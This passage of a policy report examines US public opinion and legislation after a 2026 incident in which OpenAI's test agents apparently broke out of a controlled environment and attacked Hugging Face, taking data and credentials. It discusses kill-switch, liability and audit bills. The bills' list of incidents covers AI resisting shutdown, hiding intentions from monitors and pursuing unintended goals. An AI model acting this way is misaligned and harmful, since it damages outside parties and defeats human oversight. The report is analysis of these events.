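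The survey could detect a shift in opinion. Over the same four months, opposition to new local data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, rose from 49% to 61%. About half the second round's interviews took place in July, after the Katy crash, but one car accident is unlikely to change people's answers to a question about the whole country over ten years.

Only Rutgers University's survey included many interviews from both before and after OpenAI's admission. The interviews ran from 5 July to 1 August, and 16 of those 28 days came before the admission. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 30% of the 5,154 adults surveyed said they were angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024. The participants came from an online panel rather than a random sample, which makes the exact percentages less reliable.

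| Survey | Interviews in 2026 | Change | Could OpenAI's admission have affected it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI: 62% (2024) to 67% | No |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | More harm than good in daily life: 44% (April 2025) to 55% | No |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | Negative impact on the country: 42% (February–March) to 39% | No |
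| Gallup | Not stated | More harm than good: 31% (2025) to 39% | Unknown |
| Rutgers | 5 July–1 August | Angry about AI: 19% (late 2024) to 30% | For some respondents |

Even in the Rutgers survey, the breach can explain at most part of the rise in anger, which built up over an unknown part of a nearly two-year period. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely moved and stood at 46%, but confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

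News of a dangerous AI system should worry supporters of both parties, so it does not easily explain why their views moved in opposite directions. The change of president in January 2025 is a more likely cause. Pew found a similar reversal in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

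### Jobs, data centres and electricity bills

Worry about jobs grew alongside the general hostility to AI. Quinnipiac found that the share of people expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in a year, a bigger increase than in the share expecting more harm than good. In Gallup's polling, the share expecting job losses rose from 73% to 79%. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

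The evidence points to worry about jobs more than to incidents as the explanation, though not decisively. Gallup found that the belief that AI does more harm than good rose most among adults under 30, by 11 points in a year. The share of that group expecting fewer jobs rose by 13 points. But young people also use chatbots more and may see more stories about chatbots going wrong. Disliking AI may also make people readier to believe that it will destroy jobs.

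Data centres annoy people for reasons that have little to do with what an AI system does. When Quinnipiac offered opponents of a local data centre three reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Someone whose power bill has risen might tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good without having any accident in mind.

A trend line combines all these influences. Isolating the effect of one incident would require comparing people who had heard of it with similar people who had not, both before and after it happened. Rutgers could approximate this by comparing the anger of respondents interviewed before 21 July with that of respondents interviewed after. But the two groups might differ in other ways, and some of the later respondents would not have heard the news.

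### Telling people about the breach

In August 2026, many Americans apparently had not heard of the Hugging Face breach. That summer, the messaging firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), most participants learned of the breach from the firm.

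The first groups, on 28 and 29 July, heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, as the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had warned. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the groups on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the breach. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says many participants were horrified. Several brought up films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

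That is close to what Slovic's account predicts. The breach injured nobody, but it persuaded people that worse events were possible, which expert warnings had failed to do. The evidence is weak, though, because Engagious does not give the size of its groups and had no comparison group that heard the new script without the breach. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. The firm was looking for messages that build support for safety rules, and participants in the first round had supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

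The tests also suggest why national surveys might miss an incident's effect. A story can alarm people who listen to it for several minutes without changing the country's average level of concern, because most people never hear it or hear only that some company was hacked.

### Whom the public wants to hold responsible

Few national surveys cover who should be held responsible when AI causes harm, and the wording of the questions limits what the answers show. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 how far they agreed that generative AI systems "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions". About 65% agreed at least somewhat, and 11% disagreed.

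Taken literally, that means a majority blamed the machine, though only 20% of the same respondents agreed that these systems "can distinguish what is right and wrong". So at least 45% must have wanted to hold the systems responsible without agreeing that they could tell right from wrong. And 41.5% agreed that the systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", which would normally be a reason to blame the humans.

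These answers resemble what Lima and colleagues found, which was that people wanted to punish machines even though they attributed no mental states to them. The answers may also result from the question, which was worded as if the system makes decisions and did not mention the company that built it or the person who used it. Many respondents may have agreed because they wanted somebody to answer for the harm, and the system was the only candidate.

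People do want companies to take responsibility for their machines when pollsters raise the possibility. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted "accountability from the companies that put them on the road". The Katy crash cannot have prompted that view, because the report appeared on the day of the crash, 19 June. The quoted phrase is the reporter's summary, so it is unclear whether Texans meant compensation, fines or more openness.

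Most Americans also say the government has done too little to regulate AI. In Annenberg's survey, 65% said so in the first round and 68% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. The second round ended before OpenAI admitted to the breach.

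## How framings of agency reach legislation

Legislators have to decide what is wrong with AI before they can regulate it, and each description of the problem suggests a remedy. Someone who thinks people trust a bank's loan-scoring program too much will want the bank to test the program's accuracy and let rejected applicants request a human review. Someone who sees AI as a dangerous actor will want the power to shut it down. Someone who blames careless companies will want auditors to inspect them and victims to be able to sue.

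Legislators have tried all of these remedies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can stay alert to automation bias, a term the act itself uses. A 2026 bill in Congress would let the US government order an AI system shut down. European rules that apply from 9 December 2026 make manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective software.

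One bill can also combine several remedies. AB 1018, a California proposal from 2025, included performance tests, outside audits and a right to appeal automated decisions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Which remedy helps also depends on the kind of system. An emergency shutdown order would be of little use to a loan applicant whose file lists a debt she has already paid.

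### California bars the autonomy defence

California's governor signed *Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025) in October 2025. In lawsuits over harm from AI, the law bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the system from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations.

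Suppose the tenant poisoned by a faulty boiler sued the housing association in California for negligence. The association could not argue that its ranking program had acted alone. It could still argue:

- **Causation:** the boiler would have poisoned the tenant before any engineer could have arrived.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody at the association could have expected the program to miss gas faults.
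- **Others' fault:** the seller had hidden the test results.

The foreseeability defence may weaken the law's ban on blaming the machine alone. A company that says its system acted autonomously usually means that nobody could have predicted what the system would do. The law still allows that argument, which is the best one for holding the machine solely responsible. The law also doesn't prevent blame leakage, because a defendant can still try to shift fault to a user or to the victim.

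The Senate committee's analysis shows that legislators were trying to stop an excuse before it caught on. The committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully. It cited only one attempt, the Air Canada case, and relied on a news report that wrongly attributed the tribunal's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. The misquotation made the company sound bolder than it was, and it became part of the official case for the law.

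The misquotation did not necessarily produce the law. One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, was mainly worried about children. It feared that social media companies would spend decades in court arguing that autonomous AI should bear responsibility instead of them.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that judges might read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The committee described the April 2025 version of the bill as containing only the ban, but the final law expressly protects all three kinds of evidence. Legislators seem to have given the opponents most of what they asked for.

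One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, admitted that the bill would not make it easier for victims to prove their case. The law's main benefit is to save victims the time and money of answering an argument that courts would probably have rejected.

### Electronic persons and the laws against them

AB 316 prevents companies from treating a machine as the responsible party. In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission to study several ways of paying for harm done by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option, almost the opposite of AB 316, was to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

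The resolution is one of the clearest examples of lawmakers attributing agency to machines. It opened with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, and stated that the more autonomous robots become, the less they can be considered simple tools, which is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. An electronic person could fill that gap only if it had money, so somebody would have to provide its funds or insurance. A manufacturer might then pay a modest sum into the robot's fund and leave victims to recover what they could from that fund.

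In 2018 more than 150 European specialists in law, robotics and ethics signed an open letter against electronic personality for robots. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do and that science fiction and sensational news stories had distorted people's view of robots. The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems should have no legal personality.

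Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. These laws are weak evidence of alarm about AI, because they also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. Utah's list includes bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects. Legislators were at least partly responding to campaigners who wanted legal rights for rivers and lakes, and Idaho passed its law before ChatGPT was released.

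Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying or owning property, and generally make the owner or user responsible for the harm they cause. The liability rule matters much more than the denial of personhood, since no American court has held that a chatbot is a person. It could leave an ordinary customer paying for a mistake that only the developer could have prevented.

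### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A draft of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

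These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the system from running and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to restrict the system or turn it off. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would go up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order.

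An incident would count if the system did any of the following:

- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down
- hid a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- behaved in a way nobody intended and killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

All of these describe what the machine does. If a company turned off its safety filters or ignored an alarm, that alone would not count as a covered incident. The word "intention" also attributes a mental state to the software, which could cause trouble in court because the draft doesn't say how anyone would prove that state.

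The sponsors presented the bill as a response to two events. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says that OpenAI's model "went rogue" and that the government recently had to use an export law to take two of Anthropic's models offline. The Commerce Department had restricted foreigners' access to those models in June, after researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Lieu called the export rule "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and argued that the government needs options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

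Klonick thinks the bill is the wrong remedy and that the story of a rogue machine led Congress to it. She argues that a kill switch is meant for a machine too powerful to control and does nothing about a careless company that has no outside oversight and no clear liability to its victim. She would require companies to report incidents, undergo independent audits of how they contain their models, meet security standards for internal tests and be liable for harm to outsiders.

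She also warns that a poor rule can be hard to replace. Her example is the privacy regulation that covered websites in cookie notices, which has survived although few people think it works well.

However, shutdown and reporting duties make sense whoever is to blame. A factory fits an emergency stop button to a press because workers and engineers make mistakes, not because anyone thinks the press is malicious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, supported the bill partly because no law ensures that companies can stop a system "when it malfunctions". Klonick's own list includes incident reporting, which the bill would require.

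But the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the breach of Hugging Face. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or using it to attack, to find its weaknesses. The draft limits red-teaming to tests "in a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when OpenAI's agents got out. OpenAI could answer that they were still in "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define.

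The revenue rule leaves another gap. One of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never sold, and even a successful new product has no earnings from the year before its release. The department could fix this, because the draft lets it redefine which companies and systems the law covers, though not what counts as a covered incident.

The dates help explain the mismatch. Every page of the draft is stamped "July 13, 2026", three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Lieu's staff had apparently written most of the bill without knowing about the breach he later used to promote it. The June export controls are more likely to have prompted the bill. The version Lieu introduced still excluded testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

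Klonick is therefore right that the bill does not cover the place where this breach began, but headlines about the breach cannot have led the bill's sponsors to choose a kill switch. A switch probably would not have helped, because OpenAI could already stop its test, and after the alert of 27 June the staff on call decided there was no need to stop it. Reporting the alert to a regulator might have changed the outcome, if the regulator had understood it better than OpenAI did.

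### Senators turn to liability

By autumn, some senators were paying more attention to the companies. On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, treated AI agents as products rather than as wrongdoers in their own right. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, and if a product made recklessly does serious damage, its makers should be responsible (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He also said "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

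The day before, Hawley had announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also confirm that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, and to people who use an agent to commit crimes. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, had introduced the bill by 1 October, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

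Criminal law is one area where a machine's independence can help its maker. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders. If nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone with the required intent. Recklessness is easier to prove because it usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The warnings OpenAI's staff saw in May and June would be important evidence of it.

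In civil cases, a recklessness standard could be a step backwards for victims. Ohm pointed out that they can already sue under state negligence and product liability law, which do not require them to show that a company knew of the danger. A federal recklessness rule would help them only if it added to those claims rather than replacing them. Ohm wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Even that might not cover the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents took data and credentials.

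On 29 September, without waiting for Congress, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the breach, under the state's law on unauthorised computer access. The group has asked the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking money. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

Most of the Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The day before the hearing, the heads of several AI companies had signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but a victim can't enforce a moral commitment in court.

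In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). She and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, also proposed the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Klonick's list than the AI Kill Switch Act is, but as introduced it would stop states from imposing new duties of their own in those areas. In November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast had seen no new bill text by the end of the month.

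### Colorado and the European Union

While Congress debated, Colorado passed a law in 2026 on how to divide fault between an AI system's developer and its deployer. The state had adopted a broader AI law in 2024, mainly about discrimination in decisions in areas like jobs and loans, but postponed it before it took effect.

Dividing fault in this way makes it harder for either company to avoid responsibility by blaming the other. If a hiring program wrongly screens out older applicants, the developer can say, much as Workday did, that the employer made the decision, and the employer can say that it relied on the developer's software. A court that divides the fault can hold both responsible, though the victim may then have to collect from each.

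The European Union has gone further for physical injuries. Since 1985, manufacturers there have had to pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. A revised directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive addresses autonomy directly by requiring courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

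The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. England's criminal courts, by contrast, still presume that a computer worked properly.

The directive leaves out many of the harms AI is likely to cause. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a lost job or a damaged reputation. The executive in Matthias's stranded lift could not use it to claim compensation for the missed half hour. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive to help people prove carelessness in a wider range of cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

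### How much framing explains

Bills inspired by stories about rogue machines mostly don't ask for shutdown powers, which suggests that the stories aren't producing the wrong laws. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September 2026, would require a federal standards agency to publish guidance on securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The hearing with "Rogue AI" in its title was mostly an argument about companies' liability and safety duties. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes chatbots that "participate in criminal activity", as if they were accomplices, but Florida's attorney general wants the companies to pay fines and compensate victims in such cases.

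Many of the ideas are also older than the breach.

| Federal proposal | Main remedy | Earliest known version | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability claims against AI companies | Autumn 2025 | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | June 2026 draft | Introduced in the House; sponsors revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown powers and incident reports | 13 July 2026 draft | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
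| Stop Rogue AI Act | Security standards and guidance | September 2026 | Introduced in the House |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking | Late September 2026 | Introduced in the Senate |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits against developers | October 2026 | Published as a draft |

Hawley's record shows that a legislator's picture of AI only loosely determines the remedy he proposes. In the autumn of 2025 he and Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. In the same week he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed a government testing programme for advanced AI, Reason (2025) reported. That bill already listed "loss-of-control scenarios" among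 the dangers. Hawley evidently saw AI both as a defective product and as a machine that might escape control.

Framing had more influence on the wording of the AI Kill Switch Act. The drafters pictured machines that resist, hide and pursue their own goals, and their list of incidents leaves out negligence by companies. They had that picture before they knew of any attack by OpenAI's models. It probably came from years of argument about AI safety, and perhaps from the films that Engagious' focus groups mentioned.

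The breach mainly gave the sponsors a better argument for their bill. In August, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) cited further unauthorised hacks as a reason to hurry. The sponsors did not rewrite the bill after 21 July to cover internal tests. Doing so would have been good evidence that the incident had changed their minds about the remedy.

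The breach has not yet led to a federal law. In mid-September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senators in both parties expected no vote on AI soon. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, still hoped to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ended in early January.
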